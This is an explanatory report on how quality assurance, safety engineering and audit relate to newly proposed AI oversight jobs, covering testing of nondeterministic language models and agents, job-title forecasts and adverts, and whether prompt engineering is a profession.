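# New jobs for overseeing AI in engineering organisations, and how they relate to quality assurance

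## What do quality assurance and safety staff do, and what does AI change for them?

Engineering organisations build artificial intelligence (AI) into their products, as when a car maker fits a camera system that recognises pedestrians, and use it to make those products, as when a software team has an AI system write some of its code. Both uses need checking, and employers, consultants and researchers have proposed new jobs to do it, including evaluation engineer, AI auditor and trust officer. But engineering firms have employed people to check products and processes for about a century, and how much the new jobs add depends on what those people already do.

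### The existing functions

At a company that makes controllers for passenger lifts, the electronics and software that move the car and open its doors, quality assurance (QA) consists of the planned activities that give confidence that a controller will meet its requirements. *Quality Assurance vs Quality Control*, a reference page from the American Society for Quality (ASQ), distinguishes QA, which concerns how a firm makes a product, from quality control, which is the inspection of the result. A QA engineer at the lift company writes the rule that a second engineer must review every software change before release, and checks that teams follow it. A quality control inspector measures circuit boards from the line against their tolerances. ASQ dates quality control to the 1920s and mass production, and QA to the 1950s, when industries with public health and safety at stake wanted independent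 verification.

In software firms, "QA" is often the name of the testing team. According to IEEE's *Quality assurance*, its work also covers standards for code review, requirements for test coverage, and the continuous integration pipeline, which automatically builds and tests the software after each change.

Verification checks that a product meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. The lift company verifies a controller by blocking the door sensor and checking whether the doors reopen within the specified half second. It validates the controller by installing one in a hospital and watching whether porters can get a bed through before the doors close. A controller can pass verification and fail validation if the specification didn't account for beds. *Quality Basics* (2017), a University of Connecticut guide to quality in software development, says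 the purpose of quality assurance and quality control is to meet both requirements and user needs.

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that keeps a system's malfunctions from causing harm. At a lift company, for example, a safety engineer lists the ways a faulty controller could injure someone. One is that the car could move with its doors open, so the engineer requires a separate interlock that cuts power to the motor whenever a door is open. An assessor from outside the project then examines the interlock and the list. Several industries have detailed standards for this work.

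Internal auditors work furthest from the product. The Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA, defines internal audit as an independent, objective service that gives an organisation assurance and advice on its governance, risk management and controls. An internal auditor at the lift company does not test controllers. She picks thirty software releases from the past year, asks for the record of the second engineer's review of each, and reports to the board that four records are missing. Quality departments also carry out audits, and ASQ counts auditing as part of quality assurance. The main difference is that the internal auditor answers to the board.

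### The three lines model and independence

Many organisations arrange these duties according to the three lines model. Operating teams form the first line, so the engineers who design the lift controller are also responsible for the risk that it fails. Risk specialists form the second line. They set rules, and they monitor and challenge the first line. The IIA lists quality assurance among their subjects. Internal audit is the third line and reviews the work of the other two.

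Firms used the three lines model before it became formal guidance. Britain's Financial Services Authority noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence", according to *The Three Lines in 2026*, a history and critique by Protecht, which sells risk-management software. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published its own version in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. It revised the model again on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* page, but Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds the core structure unchanged.

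The lines describe roles and match an organisation chart only loosely. A tester who sits inside a development team and reports to its manager does first-line work, whatever her title, while a QA engineer who writes company-wide release rules does second-line work. The IIA allows firms to blend the two. It also says that second-line staff are part of management and so never fully independent of it, whoever they report to. This limit matters for any new oversight job.

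Independence means that whoever judges a piece of work neither made it nor gains from a particular verdict. An engineer who misread the specification when she wrote the door software will probably misread it again when she tests the software, and her test will pass. A manager whose bonus depends on the shipping date has a reason to find the evidence sufficient. The IIA applies both conditions to internal auditors, who answer to the board, have free access to people and records, and decline to give assurance on any activity they recently ran.

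In *Tone at the Top* (2026), its newsletter for boards, the IIA insists that independence does not mean isolation and encourages auditors to share information with risk staff. How closely the two can work together is disputed. The 2026 statement lets a head of internal audit take on second-line duties under safeguards, but Protecht's head of risk research objects that safeguards do not resolve every concern about people reviewing their own work. An auditor who helps engineers design controls for an AI system, perhaps because nobody else in the firm knows how, faces the same problem.

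### What AI changes

Conventional testing relies on the same input producing the same output. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding tools, can produce different outputs from the same input. They generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a score y for every candidate token and turns the scores into probabilities, so that candidate i has probability e^(y_i/T) divided by the sum of e^(y_j/T) over all candidates j, where T is the "temperature". The program then draws the next token at random using those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. If there are two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 73 per cent at a temperature of 1 and over 99.99 per cent at 0.1. At zero, the model should always pick the highest-scoring token, so its output should never vary.

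In practice, a model's answers to the same question can vary. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) set five models to zero temperature and gave them the same multiple-choice questions ten times. Accuracy on some tasks differed by as much as 15 per cent between runs. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, gave the same answer in all ten runs to only half of the college mathematics questions. When the researchers ran a small model on their own machines, without the techniques that suppliers use to serve many customers quickly, the variation disappeared. They suspect those techniques cause the variation but could not inspect the suppliers' services to confirm it.

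The models in that experiment are old, and newer ones may well be steadier on such questions. But *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, cites Atil and colleagues for a remaining shift of a few points, largest in reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of intermediate steps in which an early divergence can grow, and some of them do not accept a temperature of zero.

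An AI system can answer the same question differently each time, so a tester has to ask it repeatedly. Suppose an AI assistant for lift mechanics gives a dangerous answer to a certain question one time in ten. A tester who asks once will see a pass nine times in ten. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, she must ask 29 times, assuming the runs are independent. If the fault appears once in a hundred runs, she must ask 299 times. Her result is then a rate with a margin of error, and somebody has to decide which rate is acceptable. Software testers call a test with intermittent results "flaky", and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) also makes this comparison. But testers generally treat flakiness as a defect to remove, while this variation is part of how the AI assistant works.

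Repetition helps only if the tester can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Software engineers call the difficulty of doing this the test oracle problem, where the oracle is whatever supplies the expected result. For the lift doors, the specification gives the expected result, which is half a second. For the mechanics' assistant, there may be no specification of a good answer, and several different answers may be equally good. Huo and colleagues add that acceptability can depend on the reader, so a reply that suits a technical lead may be useless to a product manager. Auditors have the same problem. Accountants require "suitable criteria" before they give assurance on anything, and the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) used their model as its template for AI. CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) also concedes that nobody can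 formally guarantee that a system's outputs are fair.

Another model can write the expected answers, but those answers may be wrong. In a small study within *Nexus* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small and inexpensive model, to write tests from plain descriptions of what a program should do. Roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the faulty tests had a wrong expected result, while a much smaller share had an invalid input. These figures don't show how often the model's tests were faulty overall, and stronger models presumably do better. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eistv, 2026) tested whether models could work out expected results from business requirements alone, and found some success, with large differences between models and between bugs. The paper also points out that the problem grows as people without programming expertise come to rely on AI-written code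 that they cannot check.

Testers can work around a missing oracle. One way is metamorphic testing, a technique from the 1990s in which the tester checks how outputs relate to each other rather than whether each one is correct. For example, if a mechanic asks the assistant the same question in two wordings, the safety advice should agree, and a tester can check this without knowing the ideal reply. Agreement doesn't prove the advice is correct, since the assistant may be wrong both times.

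An AI system's behaviour can also change after testing. The lift company might sell a model that predicts motor failures from vibration and was trained on lifts in office buildings. Its predictions may worsen in hospitals, where lifts run day and night, even though nobody has changed the code. Engineers call this data drift. Editing a prompt, the written instructions that steer a language model, can fix one answer and spoil others. A firm that rents a model over the internet also does not control when the supplier updates it or how the supplier runs it. *M-GATE* does not claim that its own runs are exactly reproducible, because the supplier controls how the model is run. A QA department normally uses the firm's own record of changes to decide what to retest, but some of these changes never enter that record. Vince Desmond, in *How the global test, inspection, and certification sector is responding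 to AI*, reported from a meeting in March 2024 that the leaders of certification bodies were not entirely sure how to test a system whose outputs might change with every new piece of data.

The last change concerns agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as databases, command lines or other programs. An agent can do harm directly, for example by deleting a file, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm when a person relies on it. Huo and colleagues give the example of a bank that hands loan approval to an agent and so brings security and compliance risks into the rest of its processes. They argue that testers should examine the agent's trajectory, the full record of its reasoning steps, tool calls and their results, because many failures don't show in the final output. In a run of 50 to 200 steps, a bad choice at step 7 may become visible only at step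 50. Testers must also check side effects, such as which records the agent altered, and someone must decide in advance which actions need a person's approval.

The tools for testing AI agents are immature. Standard measures of test coverage, such as the share of code lines that the tests run, do not capture which tools an agent chooses or the order of its steps, and no accepted replacement exists. Huo and colleagues cite a survey of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8 per cent of tests concerned qualities such as security, performance or resilience.

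### Two things to oversee

These difficulties affect the two uses of AI differently. When AI is inside the product, its varying behaviour reaches the customer directly. The lift company must decide what error rate it will accept in its failure predictor, gather evidence before release that the predictor meets it, and keep monitoring the predictor afterwards. This is mostly verification, validation and safety work on an unfamiliar kind of component. A bank's loan agent also counts as AI inside the product, because its decisions are the service that customers receive.

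When AI helps to build a product, the product itself may be quite ordinary. If a coding agent (an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes software with limited human input) writes the door software, the old test still shows whether the finished code reopens the doors in half a second. But the process that produced the code has changed, and with it the rules on who reviews what, how much code a reviewer can read carefully, and which systems the agent may access. Overseeing that process is quality assurance in its original sense. Staff also need to rethink how to keep checks independent, because an agent that writes both the code and the tests can carry the same misreading of the specification into both.

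Both can occur in a single project, as when a coding agent builds the failure predictor, but they require different skills. Someone good at estimating error rates may not be good at supervising a flow of code changes, so a job title that covers both may not describe either job well.

### New professions or new skills

The central question is whether these changes call for new professions or for new skills in existing ones. One argument for building on existing professions is that the core ideas of specification, hazard analysis, independent review and audit evidence carry over, and techniques such as metamorphic testing come from the software testing literature. Accountants' methods may carry over too. ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) reports that Mark Cankett, a Deloitte partner who works on AI assurance, told an accountants' conference that a huge amount of what their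 profession had built could be reused. AI assurance means evaluating whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result. Deloitte sells these services, so he had an interest in the claim, but the overlap with the accountants' model is clear.

Too few people have expertise in both AI and assurance. Desmond reported that AI specialists at the 2024 meeting admitted to limited competence in standards, assurance and testing, while testing and certification leaders admitted that they needed to invest in AI expertise. He concluded that quality professionals should learn and collaborate, as the chief executive of their professional body, the Chartered Quality Institute, might be expected to. In 2021 the CDEI had made professionalisation and specialised skills one of six priorities, and it expected AI assurance to become a significant economic activity in its own right.

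To become a separate profession, overseeing AI would need more than a shortage of skills. It would need a body of knowledge that testers, safety engineers and auditors do not already share, employers who hire for it separately, and some way to qualify practitioners and hold them to account. If a competent tester can learn repeated sampling and how to read trajectories (records of an AI agent's steps) within a few months and keep her old title, the existing professions will absorb the work. The outcome could also depend on how AI is used, since AI in the product puts more strain on testing methods, while AI as a worker puts more strain on how review is organised.

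## Which new jobs have been proposed for overseeing AI?

Consultants, journalists and employers have drawn up lists of new AI jobs. The lists mix predicted jobs with jobs that firms are trying to fill, and most include many jobs outside oversight. For instance, LinkedIn links AI to 1.3 million new roles such as AI engineers, according to the World Economic Forum (2026), but AI engineers mainly build systems.

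### Early forecasts

Staff at the consultancy Accenture published one of the earliest lists in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2017. *The Jobs That Artificial Intelligence Will Create* drew on a study of more than 1,000 large companies already using or testing AI, and divided the new work into three categories. Trainers teach a system how to perform. Yahoo's engineers, for example, were teaching software to recognise sarcasm on social media and had reached at least 80 per cent accuracy. Explainers, in the words of a chief data scientist at Accenture, are "responsible for making AI explainable". Sustainers keep a system working as intended once it is in use.

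Accenture's team called these jobs novel and said that the skills they required had "no precedents", but the evidence for that is thin. The team looked only at companies that had already adopted AI, and a reader complained in a comment that the article gave no numbers for the jobs. The Yahoo example shows engineers doing a new task, not a firm creating a new post. A sustainer's work also has an obvious precedent in the quality engineer who monitors a production process after launch.

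Two of the researchers, Paul Daugherty and H. James Wilson, proposed specific job titles a year later, in a May 2018 talk to a class at MIT's business school that Eastwood reported in *How artificial intelligence is reimagining work*. Daugherty wanted a chief AI officer who would combine the skills of a chief information officer and a human resources manager. Wilson proposed a data compliance officer, to help a company make ethical decisions about data, and an algorithm forensic analyst, to explain its models to people inside and outside the firm. They also expected AI to become a priority for every executive, as earlier technologies such as cloud computing had, so it is unclear how long a firm would need a separate chief AI officer.

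KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, forecast five sought-after AI jobs based on its own projects and those of its clients, according to Quartz's *The five most important new jobs in AI, according to KPMG*. One of them was AI ethicist. According to the World Economic Forum's *These are the 5 most impactful jobs in AI, research finds* (2019), KPMG expected firms to fill the posts by retraining staff as well as by hiring, and thought that a person with no technical skills might have the background for the ethicist's job.

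### Forecasts since 2025

Robert Capps, a former editorial director of *Wired*, proposed a longer list in *A.I. Might Take Your Job. Here Are 22 New Ones It Could Give You* (*The New York Times Magazine*, 2025). He sorted the jobs into trust, integration and taste. Most of the oversight jobs are in the trust group: AI auditor, AI translator, AI ethicist, and trust authenticator or trust director. According to FlexOS's *What Comes After the Replacement Talk?* (2025), people in these jobs would verify, explain and validate what AI systems do, especially in fields such as finance, law and health care. The integration group includes an AI assessor, an AI trainer and an "AI personality director", who would make sure a chatbot sounds like its brand. The taste group consists of designers who choose among what AI can produce, and it has little to do with oversight.

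Capps based his list on interviews with academics such as the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and with an executive at LinkedIn. The hosts of TechSupport's *22 Jobs For An AI Future*, who interviewed him, said he used AI first and then turned to people. His list is informed opinion about the future, and he did not present it as a survey of employers.

The argument for the trust group is stronger than the evidence for its job titles. An AI system cannot accept moral responsibility, so a person has to take responsibility for any decision it helped to make. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, calls the people who would do this "sin eaters". But the argument shows only that firms need a named person. At a lift company, the engineer who signs the safety file for a door controller already has that responsibility, and the company could ask her to sign for an AI component too. A separate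 trust authenticator makes sense only if she cannot judge the component, or if the firm has so many outputs to judge that the work is a full-time job.

The Economist's account, which Mint republished in February 2026, opens with a spoof advert for a "killswitch engineer" who stands beside OpenAI's servers, ready to unplug them. It then describes jobs that people hold. Data annotators, now often experts in law or medicine, help to train models. Forward-deployed engineers install and adapt AI tools at a client's site. Robotaxi firms need remote troubleshooters to help passengers locked inside broken-down cars. AI risk-and-governance specialists work to stop AI agents from leaking data or crashing a company's operations, and a research group led by Cisco found that this was the fastest growing of 50 IT jobs. Unlike Capps's account, this one rests partly on hiring data, although Cisco sells to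 IT departments.

KPMG's *Agents of change* (2025), published in December, proposes eight jobs for firms that use AI agents. Three concern the design of the workforce: a workforce planning architect, an AI architect and an orchestration engineer, who writes the long instructions that steer agents. Two concern operations: an AI training and development lead and an AI performance manager. The other three concern governance: an AI governance and risk specialist, an AI security specialist and an AI ethicist. KPMG supports the proposal with a survey in which 57 per cent of global enterprises had introduced formal AI oversight committees or roles. That figure does not show demand for the eight jobs, because a firm can set up a committee without hiring anyone. The paper ends by offering KPMG's services to firms that want to reorganise in this way.

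The same paper advises executives to tell staff that the new opportunities will often come from "evolving existing positions", with retraining prioritised over outside hiring. KPMG's *AI Agents Are Moving Into Production* (2026) similarly describes readiness for agents as a matter of skills, clear roles and accountability among the people who direct them. So a firm that coins new titles also expects current employees to do much of the work. KPMG's head of AI had earlier written in Fortune (2025) that some organisations were creating "Agent Bosses", and asked who should be responsible for maintaining the agents.

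### Jobs that employers have advertised

Employers' own lists of new jobs also include forecasts. The Daily Herald's *As AI reshapes the job market, here are 16 roles it has created*, a reprint of a Washington Post article, covers companies including Salesforce, Adobe, Pinterest and KPMG. Two of the KPMG jobs, adoption strategist and agent operations manager, were still "upcoming". Other jobs in the article were open or filled. Adobe had recently posted an opening for a prompt engineer to design and test instructions for AI agents. In the article, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a research institute, said some of the new titles would probably turn out to be "cul-de-sacs".

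KPMG's job adverts use plainer titles than its forecasts. In early 2026 it advertised for an *Associate Director, AI Model Manager* to run the roadmaps and controls for its AI models and make sure that each model meets the requirements for release, including testing and validation. Candidates needed at least eight years in programme or product management, but experience of managing AI models was only "preferred", as was a certificate in project management. KPMG was evidently willing to hire an experienced programme manager who would learn about AI on the job.

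In May 2026, KPMG advertised for a *Technical Product Manager* to lead a team that monitors and evaluates AI systems in its audit business. The manager builds dashboards that record what agents did and when people intervened, traces faults to their causes, and works with audit specialists and with risk and compliance staff so that the evaluations support the firm's standards for audit quality. KPMG required extensive knowledge of generative AI and of ways to evaluate it, such as automated scoring and the detection of invented facts, but did not require the manager to write production code.

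Other adverts are for AI oversight jobs in existing departments. KPMG advertised for a *Manager, AI Security Controls Program* in its enterprise security organisation. It also advertised for an *Associate Director, AI Platform Operations & Enablement* in a technology department, to handle access controls, cost management and model monitoring and to produce evidence that the controls work. The risk consultancy Kroll advertised for a *Manager, AI Assurance & Governance, Cyber Advisory* in its cybersecurity practice.

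Capps described the AI auditor as a job of the future, and firms now advertise for one. Deloitte's *AI Management Systems Audit Manager*, advertised in August 2026, audits AI management systems, meaning an organisation's documented policies and processes for AI, against the relevant standards. The ideal candidate has experience of auditing management systems and knowledge of AI. In July 2026 the Canadian bank BMO was looking for a senior manager of AI assurance and audit, according to the job board that carried KPMG's *Agentic AI Manager*. These adverts are stronger evidence than a forecast, but they prove only that the employers meant to hire.

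### Sorting the jobs by what the holder does

The job titles are easier to compare when the work is divided into five kinds. With the lift company's AI assistant for mechanics, for example, one person writes the instructions that steer it, another tests its answers, and a third watches it in use and steps in when it goes wrong. An auditor later examines the records, and an executive is accountable for the result if a mechanic gets hurt.

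The table sorts the main proposals in this way. Most describe a job's duties but do not state its holder's authority, so the fifth column mostly gives the authority those duties imply. The last column is a judgement based on the same duties.

| Kind of work | Title | Proposer | Main task | What the holder may decide | Nearest existing job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Prompt engineer | Adobe (advertised) | Design and test instructions for agents | Wording of the instructions | Software developer |
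| Instruct | Orchestration engineer | KPMG | Write agents' goals and connect them to tools | How much an agent may do alone | Systems integration engineer |
| Instruct | AI trainer | Accenture, Capps | Teach a system how to respond | Which responses count as good | Data annotator |
| Test | Technical product manager, AI product operations | KPMG (advertised) | Run monitoring and evaluation | Priorities for evaluation tools | Test manager |
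| Test | AI model manager | KPMG (advertised) | Get models ready for release | "High-complexity decisions", alone | Release or programme manager |
| Supervise | AI performance manager | KPMG | Oversee agents' results | Which tasks go to people or agents | Team manager |
| Supervise | Agent operations manager | KPMG ("upcoming") | Handle incidents and changes | Changes to a running agent | IT service manager |
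| Audit | AI auditor | Capps | Verify and explain what a system did | Findings only | Internal auditor |
| Audit | AI management systems audit manager | Deloitte (advertised) | Audit policies and controls against standards | Whether the evidence meets the standard | Quality systems auditor |
| Answer for | AI governance and risk specialist | KPMG | Set and enforce rules for AI use | Conditions for using AI | Compliance or risk officer |
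| Answer for | AI ethicist | KPMG, Capps | Advise on ethical use | Nothing stated; gives advice | Ethics or compliance adviser |
| Answer for | Trust authenticator | Capps | Stand behind an AI system's output | Whether to accept an output | Engineer who signs off designs |
| Answer for | Chief AI officer | Accenture | Direct the firm's use of AI | Which systems to adopt | Chief information officer |

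Some jobs fit more than one group. KPMG's technical product manager, for example, tests systems before release and monitors them in use. Explainers and AI translators do not fit neatly into any group, because they help other people judge a system but do not judge it themselves. The "answer for" group is the loosest, because a governance specialist who writes rules and an ethicist who gives advice may both lack the power to stop a project. Only a senior executive, such as the chief AI officer, clearly has that power.

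Each proposed job in the table has a plausible counterpart in an existing profession, which supports the view that current professions can take on the work. The match is closest for the auditors and weaker for the people who supervise agents, because IT service managers are not used to software that behaves differently from one run to the next.

### Shared titles and shared work

The title "AI architect" covers very different jobs. In KPMG's 2019 forecast, the architect would work out where AI could help a business, measure performance and sustain the model over time, so the job included a good deal of oversight. In the 2025 paper, the firm's AI architect chooses and deploys technology for one line of business. At Salesforce, according to the Daily Herald, an AI architect designs data pipelines, the computing environment and the core models, and needs skills in system design. A Salesforce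 architect would therefore have the wrong experience for the job KPMG described in 2019.

One job can also have several titles, sometimes within the same firm. KPMG has at least three for the person who keeps AI agents working properly after launch: AI performance manager in its December 2025 paper, agent operations manager among its "upcoming" jobs, and technical product manager in the May 2026 advert. The performance manager also manages people, but all three jobs consist largely of watching how agents perform and correcting them. Salesforce likewise uses three titles for one job: AI ethicist, ethical AI architect and AI ethics officer.

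LinkedIn told the Washington Post that a single technical role might appear under more than 40 titles, so counting these jobs by title will miss some and wrongly include others. A professional body that wanted to certify AI architects would first have to decide which of the three jobs it meant.

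## What does a prompt engineer do, and has it become a profession?

A prompt engineer writes and tests the instructions that steer a language model. Employers began to advertise the job soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which makes it one of the older new AI jobs. Researchers have therefore had time to analyse the adverts.

### The work step by step

Suppose the lift company hires a prompt engineer for its mechanics' assistant. She first writes the instructions that the model receives along with every question. She might tell it to answer only from the maintenance manual for the relevant lift, to say when the manual has no answer, and to make isolating the power the first step of any procedure inside the shaft.

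She then collects test cases, each with an input and a rule for judging the output. The input might be a mechanic's real question, such as how to replace a worn door roller, and the rule might be that the answer names the right part and mentions isolating the power. A simple program can check the part number, but a person, or another model that follows written grading instructions, has to judge the rest.

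Once she has the cases, she can compare versions of the prompt. If mechanics complain that the answers are too long, she adds an instruction to be brief, runs both versions on the cases and compares the pass rates. She can also give each version to a different group of mechanics and see which group does better, a method called A/B testing. TechRound, a British technology news site, lists A/B testing among the job's everyday tasks, along with maintaining libraries of prompts and building prompts into a firm's internal tools.

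The prompt engineer stores every prompt under version control, the system programmers use to record each change to their code, with its author and date. If answers stop mentioning the power supply on a Tuesday, she can see that a colleague edited the prompt on Monday and restore the earlier wording. She also has to record the model's version and settings, because the same prompt can produce different behaviour when either changes.

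For the same reason, she reruns the test cases whenever the model changes, even if nobody has touched the prompt. Software engineers call this regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change to check that it has not broken anything. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, found in a case study on detecting abusive text that a supplier's changes to a model could make a prompt perform worse and could affect which prompt design was better.

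Ma and colleagues argue that regression testing needs fundamental changes for language models. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025) contrasts testing them with testing web software, where tools such as Selenium operate a browser automatically and detect any difference in what the user sees. If the prompt engineer compared this month's answers with last month's in that way, nearly every case would fail, because two good answers rarely match word for word. She has to judge each answer by the rule for its case and then compare the two months' pass rates.

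### Is the new version worse?

Suppose the original prompt passes 184 of 200 cases, or 92 per cent, and the shorter version passes 176, or 88 per cent. The revision looks worse, but a different 200 questions would have given somewhat different rates. If she tested each version on its own random sample of 200 questions, she could divide the gap between the two rates by its standard error, which measures how much the gap varies by chance:

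z = (0.92 − 0.88) / √(2 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 200) = 0.04 / 0.03 ≈ 1.3

The 0.90 is the pass rate of the two samples combined. By convention, a difference counts as significant when z exceeds 1.96, because two equally good versions would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only 5 per cent of the time. They would produce a z of at least 1.3 about 18 per cent of the time, so the four-point difference could be due to chance.

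It does not follow that the two versions are equally good. With 200 cases each, this test would detect a real fall from 92 to 88 per cent only about a quarter of the time. Statisticians call that probability the test's power, and often aim for 80 per cent. The number of cases she would need for each version is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.04² ≈ 880

where 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80 per cent power. The two samples together would contain about 1,760 questions, which is a lot of work to check one added sentence.

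She can save most of that work by running both versions on the same cases. Some questions are hard for any prompt, and when each version has its own sample, one of them may get more of the hard questions by luck. With shared cases, both versions face the same questions, and she can look at the cases on which they disagree. The 200 results might divide like this:

| | Revision passes | Revision fails |
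|---|---|---|
| Original passes | 174 | 10 |
| Original fails | 2 | 14 |

The pass rates are still 92 and 88 per cent, but the versions disagree on only 12 cases, and the original does better on 10 of them. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to do better on any of those cases, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4 per cent of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the revision is worse. If the pattern held, about 290 shared cases would give her an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

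The saving depends on the two versions failing mostly on the same questions. If their failures were unrelated, they would disagree on about 36 cases, split 22 to 14, and z would again be 1.3. The model's randomness also adds disagreements, so a careful engineer runs each case several times with each version. The repeated runs make her estimate for those 200 questions more precise, but they can't reveal a fault that none of the questions triggers.

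She should also read the ten answers that got worse. Nine of them may have left out only a part number that the mechanic could look up. If the tenth left out the instruction to isolate the power, she should reject the revision whatever the value of z. QA staff make the same judgement when they grade defects by severity.

Trying many versions also inflates the best score. If she wrote twenty prompts that each had a true pass rate of 90 per cent, and their failures were unrelated, the best of them would score about 94 per cent on 200 cases by luck. She therefore needs to test the winner on a second set of cases that played no part in choosing it.

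### An advert from 2024

In July 2024 the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, advertised for a senior prompt engineer. According to *Prompt Engineer* (Vu and Oppenlaender, 2025), the post was in the institute's evaluations team and paid £65,000 to £135,000. The engineer would elicit capabilities from advanced AI systems and improve agent scaffolds, the software around a model that gives it tools and leads it through a task step by step. Candidates needed experience of techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and ReAct, in which it alternates between reasoning and actions such as a web search.

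Eliciting a capability means finding out how well a model can perform a task with the best available prompt and tools. A model that fails at a dangerous task with a poor prompt may succeed with a good one, so a careless test would understate the danger. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* refers to research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The lift company's engineer, by contrast, wants reliable answers to ordinary questions and has little use for the model's best performance.

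The protocol also gives an idea of what the work involves. It is a checklist for researchers that includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, keeping test material out of development, repairing glaring failures and reporting both negative and positive results. One part covers prompt design. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft", but most of the checklist would be familiar to anyone who runs experiments for a living.

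AISI treated prompting as relevant to more than one job. For a research post, according to a copy of the advert on the jobs site Jobijoba, it wanted experience with large language models, "potentially related to prompt engineering", and enough statistics to do power calculations like the one above. *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024), an advert published that June by AISI's parent department, DSIT, offered the same salary range as the prompt engineer advert.

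### How rare the job was

To measure demand for prompt engineers, Vu and Oppenlaender of the University of Oulu in Finland collected LinkedIn postings on 7 April 2025 from 60 countries with strong technology sectors. They searched for the exact title "prompt engineer" and for four established jobs: data analyst, data scientist, data engineer and machine learning engineer. After near-duplicates were removed, 72 postings were for prompt engineers, compared with 1,958 for machine learning engineers, the smallest of the four established groups. The paper gives a total of 20,662 postings, although its figures for the five jobs add up to 22,608. Prompt engineers make up less than half of one per cent of either total.

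The researchers then had a language model extract the skills from each posting, used software to group similar skills, and named the groups by hand. The percentages below are shares of all the skills employers mentioned for a job, with technical and personal skills counted separately.

| Skill group | Prompt engineers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and AI | 22.8% | 21.6% for machine learning engineers, 16.0% for data scientists |
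| "Agile and testing" | 18.7% | 8.5% for data analysts, the next highest |
| Cloud infrastructure | 4.9% | 7.6% across the four jobs |
| Data pipelines | 0.1% | 3.1% for data engineers |
| Communication | 21.9% | 19.6% across the four jobs |
| Problem-solving | 15.8% | 12.5% across the four jobs |
| Time and project management | 1.9% | 4.7% across the four jobs |

Vu and Oppenlaender found that prompt engineers have a distinct skill profile, which they take as evidence that employers have not folded the work into one of the four established jobs. But employers rarely hired prompt engineers, and the researchers would expect more hiring if it were a profession. They conclude that prompt engineering is a distinct skill, useful in many professions, and not a profession of its own.

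The evidence that prompt engineering jobs are scarce is stronger than the evidence that they require a distinct set of skills. Vu and Oppenlaender write that prompt engineers need significantly more testing skills than the other jobs, but their "Agile and testing" group consists mainly of the phrase "prompt engineering", with 47 mentions to A/B testing's three. The result therefore mostly shows that advertisements for prompt engineers mention prompt engineering. The statistical test also compares all five jobs at once, so differences between data analysts and data engineers, for example, could make the result significant even if the 72 prompt engineer jobs did not differ from the rest.

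Another of their counts supports the conclusion more directly. The phrase "prompt engineering" occurs 285 times among the skills in the adverts for the four established jobs and 47 times in the adverts for prompt engineers, so about six in seven mentions came from employers hiring for a different job.

The survey has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It covers one website on one day, and its exact search misses employers who use another title for the same work. The most important limit here is that it leaves out "AI engineer". The researchers excluded that title because Meesters and colleagues, who studied 367 Dutch adverts from 2018 to 2021, had found that employers used it for three different kinds of engineer, which would have made the comparison unstable. But Vu and Oppenlaender accept that AI engineers now build applications on language models, which includes writing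 prompts. The survey therefore could not show whether AI engineers had taken over the prompt engineer's work.

### Was April 2025 the peak?

Vu and Oppenlaender argue that their snapshot probably shows the job near its height. By April 2025 many professionals used language models every day but still wrote most prompts by hand. Agents that could carry out long tasks, writing and refining prompts as they went, became practical for everyday use only towards the end of that year. Employers had the most reason to hire a specialist in the months before that, if they ever had good reason to, so the researchers expect demand to have fallen since.

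A count from a single day cannot show a peak without earlier or later counts to compare it with. Demand might have been higher in 2023, when the job had the most publicity, or might have grown later as more firms put language models into their products. To test the argument directly, someone would have to repeat the search on a later date, and no such count seems to have been published.

Rawat (2026), in *Noise Is Signal*, grouped job postings by the similarity of their text and found 118 for prompt engineers among 15,368 from the third quarter of 2024. That is a larger share than Vu and Oppenlaender found, but the difference doesn't show a decline, because Rawat covered six job sites over a whole quarter and grouped postings by a different method. He also disagrees with them about what the numbers mean, treating small, coherent groups of unusual postings as an early sign of a new occupation.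 He reports that prompt engineering had formed a stable group by early 2025, but the postings he describes end in September 2024 and the preprint does not show the later data. His review of errors also includes two groups whose adverts described an ordinary machine learning engineer's duties in new vocabulary.

The most striking claim on the other side comes from SignalHire (2026), a company that sells contact details to recruiters. It reported in a press release that prompt engineering grew by 777 per cent between 2022 and 2026, but it attributed the figure to recruiters' searches in one place and to job postings in another. Prompt engineering also started from almost nothing in 2022, so it could have grown that much by 2026 and still have peaked in 2025.

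Evidence of decline is also thin. Exame's *A morte do "Engenheiro de Prompt"* (2026), a Brazilian business magazine article on the "death" of the prompt engineer, relies partly on Vu and Oppenlaender's 72 postings, so it is not independent confirmation. TechRound reports that product, data and engineering staff are gradually taking the work back, but gives no figures. LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing American jobs for 2026 put AI engineer first and did not include prompt engineer in its top ten, according to Social Media Today's *LinkedIn Shares Data on Rising Job Roles*. A job can be missing from such a list because it is shrinking, small or growing at an average rate.

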